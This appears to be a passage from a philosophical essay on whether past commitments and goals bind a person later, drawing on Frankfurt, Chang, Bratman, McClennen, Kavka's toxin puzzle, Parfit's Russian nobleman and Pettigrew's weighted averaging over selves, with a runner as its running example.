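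Much less is known about whether directives improve people's lives. When Gergel and colleagues searched the literature in 2020, they found legal and ethical analysis and three very small interview studies. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons for and against directives in 50 articles, not the directives' results. Some studies of involuntary treatment in general have found that a substantial proportion of patients later think it was justified. This evidence is indirect because most of those patients hadn't asked for the treatment in advance.

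The law on self-binding differs between countries. The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, which took effect in 2020, includes a specific procedure for it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse a treatment in advance, but it doesn't let them require doctors to override a later refusal. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish all involuntary treatment, which would rule out self-binding directives even for people who ask for them.

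### From months to decades

Nearly all of this evidence is about temptation or relapse over months. The smokers who signed presumably still wanted to quit when they lit a cigarette, and John's customers probably still wanted savings when they missed a deposit. A person with bipolar disorder may reject her own plan for a few weeks, but then she usually recovers and can say whether she is glad that her doctors followed it. The runner's indifference may be permanent. (Dementia raises a similar problem, since the person who wrote the instructions doesn't come back to judge them.)

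Some of the findings probably apply to the runner anyway. If people can't choose the right penalty for a savings plan that starts next week, they are unlikely to choose the right one for twenty years from now, when they want different things. The savings account lost its effect once customers stopped renewing their goals, and a runner who no longer cares about running has no reason to renew hers.

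The smoking trial is more hopeful because its effect outlasted the penalty. Giné and colleagues think a temporary commitment may help people form good habits. The runner might also keep running from habit after a contract ends, at least for a while. But a smoker who gets through six months has less craving to fight, while the runner may care less about running with every month in the new job.

A trial of binding people to their final goals would have to last for decades, and success would be hard to define. Ashraf and colleagues admit that even higher savings don't prove that customers were better off, because some may have needed the money while they couldn't withdraw it. Most people do at least want more savings both before and after the trial, whereas someone may lose interest in a final goal. If a contract kept the runner running for twenty years after she lost interest, her earlier self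 would call that a success, but her later self might think she had wasted her time.

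## Can deciding on a goal create a reason to pursue it?

Many people stick to a goal with no app, deposit or friend to enforce it. They treat their decision as settling the matter. If a decision could create a reason, the runner could answer the question of why she runs by deciding to run, and she would still have a reason to run after the new job had made her indifferent.

### Ending the series by deciding

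The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks that a decision can end a regress much like the one about goals. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asks what makes a desire a person's own. He compares two drug addicts who both give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition because it is about which of his ordinary, first-order desires he acts on. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers which desire he wants to act on. The first addict can say that he takes the drug against his will, since he has sided with his desire to abstain.

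Someone could ask the first addict whether he wants that second-order volition, then whether he wants to want it, and so on. Frankfurt admits that only common sense and tiredness stop people from continuing. But he thinks a person can end the series without being arbitrary. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt says this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so the man can properly reply that the further questions don't arise.

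Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that this stop is arbitrary. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another desire. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, in which case he would be a wanton about those desires. If a "decisive commitment" is merely a refusal to go to a higher order, it doesn't explain why one desire is more truly his than another. If the commitment does explain this, the higher orders seem unnecessary, because he could commit himself directly to a course of action. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains open. A detective who closes a file with half the evidence missing has stopped asking who did it, but the question still has no answer.

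Frankfurt later conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters (2016) reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He defended the idea by comparing it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the total for ever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one from another check. In the same way, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects none.

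This is a good answer to the charge that she might as well have stopped anywhere, but it doesn't show that she has stopped at something worth wanting. Repeating a sum helps because the figures have a correct total whatever anyone decides, and a second attempt often catches a mistake. If the runner asks herself ten times whether she wants to run and always answers yes, she has good evidence that she wants to. Her answers are evidence that running is worthwhile only if her desires are a reliable guide to what is worthwhile. Mill's comparison between desire and eyesight faced the same problem.

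A decision may not even remove the conflict. Velleman discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks something like Frankfurt's remedy made the man ill, because the hatred he disowned continued to affect him. Frankfurt replied that his account doesn't require anyone to hide a desire from himself. That seems fair, but the runner could side firmly with running and still want to stay in bed at six. By 1992 Frankfurt no longer relied on a decision to end the series. According to Peeters, he held instead that a person is "satisfied" with a desire when nothing in her inclines her to change her condition. Peeters objects that this makes the person passive, whereas Frankfurt had always described people as taking sides among their desires.

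Watson proposes that people have values as well as desires. A person's values are the ends she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She can reject any one of them, but only by relying on other values. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* argues that calling an end defensible doesn't make it so, since someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon could call that defensible too.

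Perhaps a stopping point is more secure if nobody chose it. P. F. Strawson argues in *Freedom and Resentment* that people can criticise particular feelings of resentment or gratitude, but that the whole framework of such attitudes neither needs nor allows an outside justification. He compares it to induction, which people don't choose and couldn't give up. Some very general human concerns may be like this, but running isn't, since plenty of people live without it and the runner expects to become one of them.

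### Deciding on something pointless

Suppose Quinn's man, who turns on radios he doesn't want to hear, hasn't started yet. He has no reason to turn on the radio in front of him and a slight reason not to, since it would run down the battery. Then he decides to turn it on. If his decision gives him a reason that outweighs his reason to save the battery, he now ought to turn on the radio. It is hard to believe that he could make this true just by deciding. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. It goes back to Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

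Decisions do affect people's reasons indirectly. If the runner decides to train for a marathon, she may arrange to meet a friend at six in the morning, and the friend waiting for her gives her a reason to get up. But she would have had the same reason if she had made the arrangement without deciding anything about the marathon. The objection is only to the idea that the decision itself gives her a reason to train.

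The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation of why decisions seem binding. In *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), he argues that an intention places a person under a requirement of consistency but doesn't give her a reason to act on it. If the runner intends to run the marathon and believes that she must train for it, she is inconsistent unless she also intends to train. She can restore consistency by deciding to train or by giving up the marathon. The requirement is strict, but it doesn't show that she should do either one in particular. It also gives her no reason to keep the goal later, because dropping an intention entirely is as consistent as carrying it out.

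The radio man shows how little a decisive commitment can justify. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. The radio man could therefore side with his desire to turn on radios, feel no conflict about it and expect none. On Frankfurt's account, the desire would be fully his own, but turning on radios would be as pointless as before. Frankfurt's account is consistent with this result, because he was explaining what makes a desire someone's own, not what makes it sensible.

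### Choosing where reasons run out

Some philosophers think that the will can, within limits, create reasons. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, imagines a man called Harry who needs a kidney. If Harry is the barista who makes your coffee, you probably have no special reason to give him one of yours. If you have committed yourself to him as a partner, you may have such a reason. You make the kind of commitment she has in mind privately, unlike a promise, which someone else has to receive. She intends her account to cover projects, such as writing a book, as well as people.

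Chang agrees that intending to give Harry a kidney wouldn't create a reason to do it. Planning to treat his need as a reason wouldn't either. If his need isn't already a reason, the plan is a kind of pretence that a clear-headed person would see through, and if it is already a reason, the plan doesn't explain why. She concludes that a commitment must be a different sort of act, that of willing his need to be a reason for you. She models this on giving a word a meaning. A teacher who is tired of saying "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" can stipulate that "glig" means all this, and from then on the word has that meaning for her.

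Chang adds a restriction that makes this more plausible. Without it, this would sound like the bootstrapping she rejects. She distinguishes reasons that people create from "given" reasons, which hold whatever anyone wills, such as the reason not to cause needless suffering. On her view, people can create a reason only when their given reasons have run out, which can happen in two ways.

In the first, the given reasons don't settle which option is better. Suppose the runner has time either to keep running or to take up the piano seriously, and neither seems better than the other. They needn't be exactly equal. If they were, a slightly better piano should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". The runner can then commit herself to running, which can give her most reason to run.

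In the second case, the given reasons favour one option, but by an indeterminate amount. Chang imagines that you are a cancer researcher close to a breakthrough, and that the anaesthetic for a kidney operation would dull your creativity. You can still make Harry's need count for more. But a created reason can never change which option the given reasons favour, so you should keep your kidney.

This restriction answers an objection that the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised against Korsgaard. If all reasons come from the will, a Mafioso could apparently will himself a sufficient reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps. On Chang's view he can't, because his given reasons are against it. The radio man can't will himself a sufficient reason to turn the radio on either, as long as the battery gives him some reason to leave it off. Chang also requires that the fact be the kind of thing that could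 count in favour of the action. You can't make wearing red shoes a reason to donate an organ, and the fact that a radio is off likewise seems unable to count in favour of turning it on.

The account still lets people add to their reasons for a bad choice. Chang accepts that willing it may give the Mafioso more reason to shoot, though never enough to justify shooting. She also suggests that a woman who has committed herself to a husband who beats her has less reason to leave than one who never did. It seems more natural to say that the commitment makes leaving harder for her without giving her any reason to stay.

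It is also unclear how an act of will could create a reason at all. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that such powers seem mysterious, and argues that social practices, moral principles, human interests and values can't adequately explain them. We may be able to do without such powers. *When Reasons Run Out* (2024) is addressed to philosophers who think that reasons come from the features of things and not from people's attitudes, and who therefore have to explain why someone who likes vanilla better than chocolate is rational to choose vanilla. It proposes, roughly, that when she can't choose by judging what she has most reason to do, she can rationally go by what she favours, although favouring it gives her no extra reason. By the same reasoning, the runner could choose running over the piano without creating a new reason to run.

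Whichever explanation is right, the regress ends before the runner's choice contributes anything to the justification. Chang can cite a given reason for the runner to use her will instead of tossing a coin, for example that it is good to take an active part in determining what one has reason to do. But Chang thinks it is misguided to ask why the runner committed herself to running rather than the piano, just as it would be misguided to ask what reason the teacher had for the meaning she gave to "glig". Stopping there is arbitrary in a sense, but it does no harm if running and the piano were both already worth choosing. Whether they were depends on given reasons, which Street and other critics of objective value deny.

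Some people who deny this still think it makes sense to adopt what they call a life goal, which is a final goal that someone organises her life around, looks for better ways to achieve, and tries to protect from change. A doctor who works hard for her own patients but never thinks about how else she could save lives doesn't have saving lives as a life goal. On this view, no fact about value makes a choice of life goal correct. People choose life goals much as they choose careers, by picturing their futures with and without them and noticing which choice they can be content with.

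How a person describes the options can affect the result. The runner may think of dark, wet mornings as training in toughness if she is leaning towards running, or as a misery she could avoid if she is leaning away from it. This flexibility helps people stick to their goals, but it also lets them talk themselves into almost anything.

Defenders of this approach avoid the bootstrapping objection by claiming less than Chang does. They say only that a life goal matters to the person who has adopted it, not that adopting it makes it worth pursuing from any other point of view. They can still criticise some choices. If a woman who is afraid to leave her house makes it her life goal to enjoy being at home, they may suspect that she is coping with her fear, and ask whether she has seriously considered anything else. But if the radio man has considered other ways of living and remains content, they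 have no further objection. Someone who asks whether radios are worth his time therefore learns only that he is happy with his choice.

### Carrying out a plan one no longer prefers

Even if a decision can't justify a goal, it might still commit a person to pursuing it. Edward McClennen argued for something like this in his defense of resolute choice, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best by her initial preferences, assuming she will carry it out, and then does so even if she would now prefer to do something else. For example, a man might log off social media after five minutes because he planned to.

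Andreou describes an apparent dilemma for any such commitment. If a person still prefers what she has committed herself to, the commitment looks redundant, and if she doesn't, keeping it looks irrational. But if it can be rational to be resolute, pre-commitment is a roundabout way of getting what a resolution would provide without the extra burden. Only people who are less resolute than they rationally could be would need to take on that burden.

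McClennen argues, mainly on practical grounds, that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones, who have to stay offline or buy the app, and that it would be odd if rationality left people worse off by their own standards. A critic can accept that being resolute benefits people but deny that each resolute act is rational. A shopkeeper might benefit from a fierce temper that deters thieves, yet still be foolish to chase an armed robber down the street. Andreou suggests that such conflicts arise from judging a way of deliberating as a whole while judging an action at a single moment. If we judge both as wholes, or both moment by moment, the verdicts agree. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't explain why the man at 1:05pm should consider the whole half-hour rather than what he wants now.

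David Gauthier argued in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that a person should be resolute about a plan only if, when the time comes to act, she can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. Pettigrew attributes a stricter condition to him, that a plan must look best at every time it covers. No plan for the social-media case meets that condition, because thirty minutes looks best at 1:05pm and five minutes looks best before and after.

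Under the weaker condition, the man should instead log off at 1:05pm. He would like thirty minutes most, but he still prefers five minutes to none. Suppose that logging off is worth 4 to him then, as before, and that never having logged on would be worth 1. Even by the preferences he has while tempted, carrying out his plan leaves him better off than having had no plan, so he has less to complain about at that point than it first seemed.

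### The toxin puzzle

These accounts have different implications for a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a poison tomorrow afternoon. The poison will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He has a machine that reliably detects intentions. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't drink. You may not arrange outside incentives, such as a bet with a friend that you will drink, or have yourself hypnotised.

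Suppose the money is worth 1,000 to you and the illness is worth −10. Intending to drink and then drinking would be worth 990. Intending to drink and then changing your mind would be worth 1,000, but you can't plan to do that, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. If you don't form the intention, you get 0.

By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not. Either way, drinking will leave you 10 worse off and gain you nothing, so you will have no reason to drink. If you can see this tonight, it's hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions just because they would benefit from having them, much as they can't believe something just because someone offers them money to believe it. MacIntosh would suggest coming to want to drink the poison, but many people can't change their preferences so easily.

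A resolute chooser has less difficulty. She compares the plans she could carry out, finds that intending to drink and then drinking is worth 990, and drinks on schedule. Because she knows she will drink, she can form the intention tonight. Gauthier's condition also allows her to drink, because when she picks up the glass, carrying out the plan leaves her with 990, while never adopting it would have left her with 0.

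The difference between McClennen and Gauthier shows up when a plan turns out badly. Suppose that a man threatens to shut down a business he shares with his brother unless his brother gives him a bigger share of the profits. The threat has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, which would be worth 10 to him, and shutting down the business would cost him 50. Its expected value is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

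This is better than not threatening, so a resolute chooser who makes the threat will carry it out if his brother refuses. By Gauthier's condition he shouldn't carry it out, because he would end up with −50 when he could have had 0 by never making the threat. But a man who accepts Gauthier's condition and knows that he does can't sincerely make the threat, so he loses whatever it might have gained him.

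Bratman thinks that stable plans are essential to human agency. People have limited time and need to coordinate with others, so they do better if they don't reopen every decision. But he doesn't think that you should drink the poison. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he argues that when someone reconsiders a plan, it matters how she will see her choice once the plan is over. At 1:31pm, the man on social media will regret it if he stayed online and won't if he logged off, which supports keeping to his plan. Someone who has drunk the poison for no further gain will wish she hadn't, so her earlier intention doesn't have the same support.

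Richard Holton concentrates on whether to reconsider an intention at all. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. If she reopens the question while she is tempted, her judgement will probably shift with her desires, and she will find good reasons to give in. So a habit of not reopening it can be reasonable. She never has to act against her current judgement about what is best, because she hasn't made a new one.

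This fits temptation well but is harder to apply to the toxin case. A person with a strong habit of not reconsidering could form the intention, collect the money and drink the toxin without thinking about it again, and the habit would have served her well. But her judgement in the afternoon isn't clouded, so she lacks the usual excuse for not reconsidering. A moment's calm thought would show her that drinking can no longer do her any good.

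The right answer to the puzzle depends on whether one judges an act by what it will achieve from now on or as part of a plan that has already brought a benefit. Philosophers haven't settled this. The runner's case differs from both temptation and the toxin puzzle, because nobody pays her later self for having made the plan, and her earlier preferences never come back.

### A plan for a whole life

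Pettigrew objects that resolute choice would give "the dead hand of the past" too much power. It implies that as soon as a person could choose a plan for her whole life, she should choose the one that best satisfies her preferences at that moment and follow it exactly from then on. If the runner had made such a plan at nineteen, it would now be irrational for her to act on any preference that conflicted with it.

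One reply is that nobody has a complete plan for her life. Bratman rightly stresses that people make partial plans and fill in the details as they go along. But a partial plan can bind someone for just as long as a complete one. For example, a nineteen-year-old can easily resolve to run three times a week until she physically can't.

Another reply is that a sensible plan would allow for changes of mind, so the nineteen-year-old could resolve to run for as long as she finds it worthwhile. But under resolute choice, she should include such a clause only if it serves her preferences at nineteen. If at nineteen she wants to run at fifty whatever she thinks of it then, the clause makes her plan worse, for the same reason that an agent normally has reason to protect its present goals.

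McClennen has a better reply, though it weakens the principle that Pettigrew attacks. He sometimes describes resolute choice as a kind of cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, in which each does better than if they couldn't rely on each other. The man on social media does better than he would by staying off, according to both his 1pm and his 1:05pm preferences. The runner who does two hard training sessions in a row is better off on both days than if she had done neither. If resolutions bind only when they also benefit the later self, a plan a woman made at nineteen doesn't bind her at fifty if she gains nothing from it.

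### When the value behind a resolution is gone

On this weaker principle, the runner can't rely on a resolution to keep her running after she stops caring. Suppose that, once she is indifferent, a year of running is worth 60 to her and a year of free mornings is worth 100. Under Gauthier's condition, she compares the 60 she gets by keeping her resolution with the 100 she would have had if she had never made it, so she may give it up. Under Bratman's, she considers whether she will later regret stopping, and if her indifference is permanent, she probably won't.

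Her higher-order desires may not help either. She now wants to be someone who loves running, and she could appeal to that desire when the love fades. But Pettigrew points out that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. A person who has no wish to be a parent may adopt a child, come to love being a parent and be glad that he loves it. The runner in her new job may likewise be glad to have lost interest in something so tiring.

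A commitment of Chang's kind can outlast both feeling and belief. Chang describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and sees no special value in him or the marriage, but is still committed to him because she keeps willing that his interests be reasons for her. So the runner could keep willing her old goal after she had stopped loving it. But Chang also says that people can unmake these commitments at will. Leaving a marriage costs a great deal because another person has come to rely on it, and Chang identifies this cost as alimony. Unless the runner has arranged for someone to rely on her in this way, she can stop willing her goal and owe nothing.

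Her resolution matters most on Holton's account. If she resolved to run even when tired, tiredness is no reason to reconsider, because the resolution was meant to overcome it. In her first month at the new job, she may be unable to tell whether she has lost interest or is only exhausted. It would be reasonable to keep running until she has had a holiday and can judge better. If she is rested and still doesn't care, reconsidering no longer amounts to giving in to temptation. She could have resolved at the start to run even if she became indifferent, but then the habit of not reconsidering would keep her from acting on a calm judgement rather than a distorted one.

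Even if running no longer interests her, she may still have a good reason to run. She might want to be a person who finishes what she starts, or to keep a promise to her daughter. Her resolution would then rest on a value she still has. If she has lost those values too, she can still do what she decided, but having decided it gives her no reason to.

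## Do a person's past values have authority over them now?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, revocable only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document. She must decide whether she should follow his present wishes or his earlier ones.

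### Whom the wife should obey

Normally, the person who receives a promise can cancel it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something clouds that person's judgement. If a friend has promised never to give you cigarettes, you can't release her by begging for one. But the middle-aged Russian is calm and of sound mind, so this exception doesn't apply to him.

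Parfit thinks the wife could still reasonably refuse. On his view, a person stays the same person over time through a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and traits of character, and these can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, it can make sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the young man she married. If she thinks of him as gone, nobody is left who can release her, and she is in much the same position as someone who promised a dying friend to help his children. Parfit doesn't think people can talk this way whenever it suits them. A man who robbed a bank this morning can't expect anyone to believe that only his past self did it.

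Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses the idea of successive selves to argue against the young man. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, then the young man signed away land that someone else was going to inherit, yet Parfit finds it plausible that a person can commit only himself. Beck also points out that the wife has had twenty years to change. If she is a new self too, she never made the promise. She may not even be married to the man who is asking, since her vows lasted until death and the young man she made them to has, in the relevant sense, died. She would then be the young man's widow and could not give the wife's consent that the document requires.

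Parfit could reply that the wife has changed much less than her husband. But as Beck says, the husband has probably kept many of his memories and traits as well, so he should keep some of his right to release her.

Beck's first and more damaging point is that the wife's case for refusing treats the Russian as one person when he signs the document and as two when he asks her to revoke it. If he is one person throughout, he was entitled to give away his future land, but he is also entitled to change his mind. If he is two selves, the older one can't cancel a promise made to the younger, but the younger one had no right to give away the older one's property.

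She may have a better reason to refuse, which is that the peasants need the land. We can separate this reason from the young man's authority by reversing the story. Suppose a young landowner is afraid of becoming a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give his estates away. Twenty years later he is a socialist and asks her to let him do it. Many people who admire the first wife for refusing would want the second wife to agree. If so, they are judging more by what will happen to the land than by which self has the right to decide.

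### The case for ignoring past desires

Even if the Russian had no wife to hold him to anything, he might still wonder whether his youthful socialism gives him some reason to give up the land. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes a more trivial case from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. A six-year-old decides that he would like to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but at fifty he really doesn't want to. Brandt asked whether the earlier wish gives him any reason to ride it.

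Most people would say no. Franklin-Hall points out that if past desires counted, people would have to get used to making sacrifices for what they used to want, just as they now make sacrifices for what they will want later. They would also have more reason to fulfil the desires they had held for longer, so it would be imprudent not to keep track of how long they had held each one. Brandt defended the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, but by 1982, according to Heathwood, Brandt had become convinced that no version of it could deal satisfactorily with desires that change.

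The roller-coaster is an imperfect test, because the boy presumably wanted the ride for fun. If so, a ride that makes him sick at fifty wouldn't give him what he wanted at six, and the example may show only that people needn't do what they once mistakenly expected to enjoy. Pettigrew discusses a similar case, in which someone prefers a roller-coaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety. One could say that her body has changed but she has always preferred whatever gives her the most physical pleasure.

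The present-aim theory gives a more general reason for ignoring past desires. It holds that a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has now or, on a stricter version, only those that aren't irrational. MacIntosh similarly says that a value can justify an action only while someone holds it. On the present-aim theory, she can still have reason to save for her old age if she cares now about how she will live then. But if she has stopped caring about what she wanted at six, or at thirty, those desires give her no reason to do anything.

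Parfit supports this theory by attacking its main rival, the self-interest theory, which tells each person to do whatever will make her life as a whole go best. That theory allows her to ignore a stranger's desires because they aren't hers. Parfit asks why she can't also ignore her own past or future desires if she doesn't have them now, since it seems odd that it should matter so much who has a desire but not at all when she has it.

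### The case for counting them

A defender of the self-interest theory can answer that the date of a desire is irrelevant. This is temporal neutrality, which Sidgwick thought self-evident about present and future goods. It explains why a young woman should pay into a pension even if she doesn't care about being old. She will want the money one day, and it doesn't matter that she doesn't want it yet. But if the date of a desire is irrelevant, her past desires should count too.

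Parfit points out that some past desires can safely be ignored because they were conditional on their own persistence. Suppose I want to swim when the moon rises. I probably want this only if I still feel like swimming then, so if I stop wanting to, there is no desire left to fulfil. Many desires for things that people expect to enjoy are like this.

Other desires aren't conditional on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows he will never see her again and will soon stop thinking about her. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. People's wishes about what happens after their death can't be conditional in this way either, if they believe death will end all their desires.

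Parfit's own ambition to be a poet is a harder case. It was what he most wanted between the ages of seven and twenty-four. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. When he was older, he had no desire to write poems, though he thought poetry mattered as much as before. If temporal neutrality applies to past desires, he had a strong reason to write poems anyway. He thought most people would find this hard to believe.

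The conclusion is even stranger if long-held desires count for more. In another of Parfit's examples, a man gives money for fifty years to a fund for saving Venice. He wants the city to survive and wants to be one of the people who saved it, whether or not he goes on caring. Then a new passion takes over and he loses interest. Say that his old desires had a combined strength of 8 and lasted fifty years, and that the new passion has a strength of 10 and will last for the five years he has left. Multiplying strength by duration gives:

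Venice: 8 × 50 = 400

New passion: 10 × 5 = 50

By a temporally neutral calculation of this kind, it would be irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

Perhaps he can ignore Venice because he has changed his mind about what is worth caring about. Parfit agrees that people can usually ignore a past desire that rested on a judgement they now reject. But the same applies to future desires that will rest on such judgements. He borrows Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, and who expects to value security and status in twenty years. The self-interest theory seems to imply that this man should not sign petitions that might embarrass his respectable older self. Parfit says that if the man thinks his later values will be worthless, it would be clearly irrational for him to give them the same weight as the values he now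 accepts. The reply also doesn't cover the poet, who never rejected the judgements behind his earlier desire.

A more modest person might wonder why her present values should be any more reliable than her earlier ones. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but it doesn't give her own past any special authority. If she should give weight to her younger self's values because that self was as likely to be right as she is now, she should give the same weight to the values of anyone else who is as likely to be right. Her past has a stronger claim if she thinks her judgement has got worse. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. But someone who believes this of herself still accepts her earlier judgement, even if she cares less about it. A runner who thinks at fifty that her job has made her shallow, for example, hasn't completely given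 up her old values.

Parfit concludes that defenders of the self-interest theory must either accept that he had a reason to write poems or stop claiming that timing doesn't matter. They could avoid this choice by applying temporal neutrality to experiences but not desires. A pensioner without money will be cold and worried, whereas the boy who wanted to be a poet isn't around to be disappointed. This explains why someone should save for her old age but can forget about the roller-coaster. But it also implies that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it affects their experience, which many people reject.

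The runner's desire to run at fifty is probably mostly conditional on her still enjoying it. If she no longer does, that desire gives her later self nothing to fulfil. But she may also want to have been a runner all her life, however she comes to feel about running. That wish is more like Parfit's ambition to be a poet, and if past desires count, it would still give her a reason to run rather than keep her mornings free.

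### Which past preferences might count

The British philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A thirsty person who wants a drink has a "now-for-now" preference, while someone who wants to be buried at sea has a preference about a later time. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare's requirement of prudence covers only preferences about the time at which a person has them, whether that time is now or later. This excludes the boy's plan for his fiftieth birthday, as most people would want. But it also excludes the runner's present wish to be running in ten years, unless she still wants to run then. So under Hare's requirement, her present wish about the future gives her no reason to protect her goal.

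In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks how past preferences about the present should count if outcomes are good because they satisfy people's preferences. He considers whether past preferences should always, never or only sometimes count equally with present ones, and finds a problem with each policy.

Satisfying a preference seems to require only that what the person wanted happens, which is why people can carry out the last wishes of the dead. If so, past preferences can still be satisfied, and they can't be dismissed on the ground that it is too late to satisfy them. A better argument for ignoring them is that only the pleasure of getting what one wants has value, and a person gets no such pleasure from a wish she has given up. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this argument also excludes important present preferences, such as his wish that his daughters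 be happy whether or not he ever finds out that they are.

If past preferences always count as much as present ones, a strong preference that someone no longer has can outweigh a weaker one they have now. Tom, for example, has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he keeps it. His sister used to be strongly against selling their childhood home, but now she mildly wants to sell. Under this policy, Tom should keep the house because her old preference was stronger, even though this would frustrate her for the sake of something she no longer wants. Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between a world of living people who are enjoying themselves and a world in which everyone is dead but things are as the dead had wanted. The policy would favour the second world if the dead had strong enough preferences.

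The remaining option is to count past preferences only sometimes. One could leave out those that people wanted satisfied only if they still held them, but Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that people have fewer of these than Parfit thinks, because having one requires a rather complicated thought. One could also give past preferences less weight than present ones, though it is hard to say why. Or one could count them only when they don't conflict with a present preference. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this last option because he is working with G. E. Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature. On that view, if satisfying Tom's sister's old wish is good in itself, it can't stop being good because she now wants something else.

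According to Franklin-Hall, the philosopher Krister Bykvist defends a policy close to the one that Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects. Bykvist thinks it would be unfair to count one person's preferences about another person's life when the other person disagrees, and that it is unfair in the same way to count an earlier self's preferences about a later self's life when the later self disagrees. On this view, Tom can sell the house, and the fifty-year-old can stay off the roller-coaster. But the former wishes of people who are dead or in a coma still count, because these people have no present wishes that could conflict with them.

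This seems to be the most attractive of these policies, because it explains why past values should give way to present ones without denying that they ever matter. But it depends on treating a person's earlier self as something like a neighbour with opinions about her life. Franklin-Hall also objects to Bykvist's claim that desires matter more if people have held them for longer. Suppose a man wanted for decades to be kept alive whatever his condition, changed his mind last year, and is now permanently unconscious. On Bykvist's claim, his older wish would seem to outweigh his recent one because he held it for much longer, but most people would follow the recent one.

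Others accept that satisfying past desires can make a person's life go better. Franklin-Hall lists Dale Dorsey's *A Theory of Prudence* (2021) among works that take this view. The view raises the question of when the person benefits. If Parfit had written a good poem at fifty, this might have made his life better at twenty, when he wanted it, or at fifty, when it happened. The first answer sounds odd but isn't absurd, since later events can affect whether someone's earlier efforts were in vain. Either way, Parfit at fifty would have been doing work he didn't want to do for the sake of his younger self, who would never know about it.

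### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew argues that a single self's preferences shouldn't settle the matter. His main example is his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He preferred his life with friends and volunteer work, but expected to prefer being a parent if he adopted. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people's core values in this way transformative. Under ordinary decision theory, he should choose whatever he most prefers, which doesn't help if his preferences depend on what he chooses.

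His solution is to treat a person as a group of selves, with the present self making decisions on behalf of the group. It should use a weighted average of their utilities:

U(option) = w_past × u_past(option) + w_now × u_now(option) + w_future × u_future(option)

Here each w is the weight that a self receives, and the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew gives no numbers for the adoption case, but suppose the selves value the two options like this:

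| Self | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 8 |
| Present | 4 | 6 |
| Future | 10 | 6 |

The last row describes two possible people. The 10 is how much he would value being a parent if he became one, and the 6 is how much he would value his life without children if he didn't.

Suppose he gives 0.1 of the weight to his past self, 0.4 to his present self and 0.5 to his future self:

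Adopting: 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.8

Not adopting: 0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.2

So he should adopt, although his present self would rather not. Now suppose he keeps the present self's weight at 0.4 but gives 0.3 each to the past and the future:

Adopting: 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.2

Not adopting: 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.6

Now he shouldn't. The decision depends on how much he owes his past self, which is the question the method was supposed to help answer.

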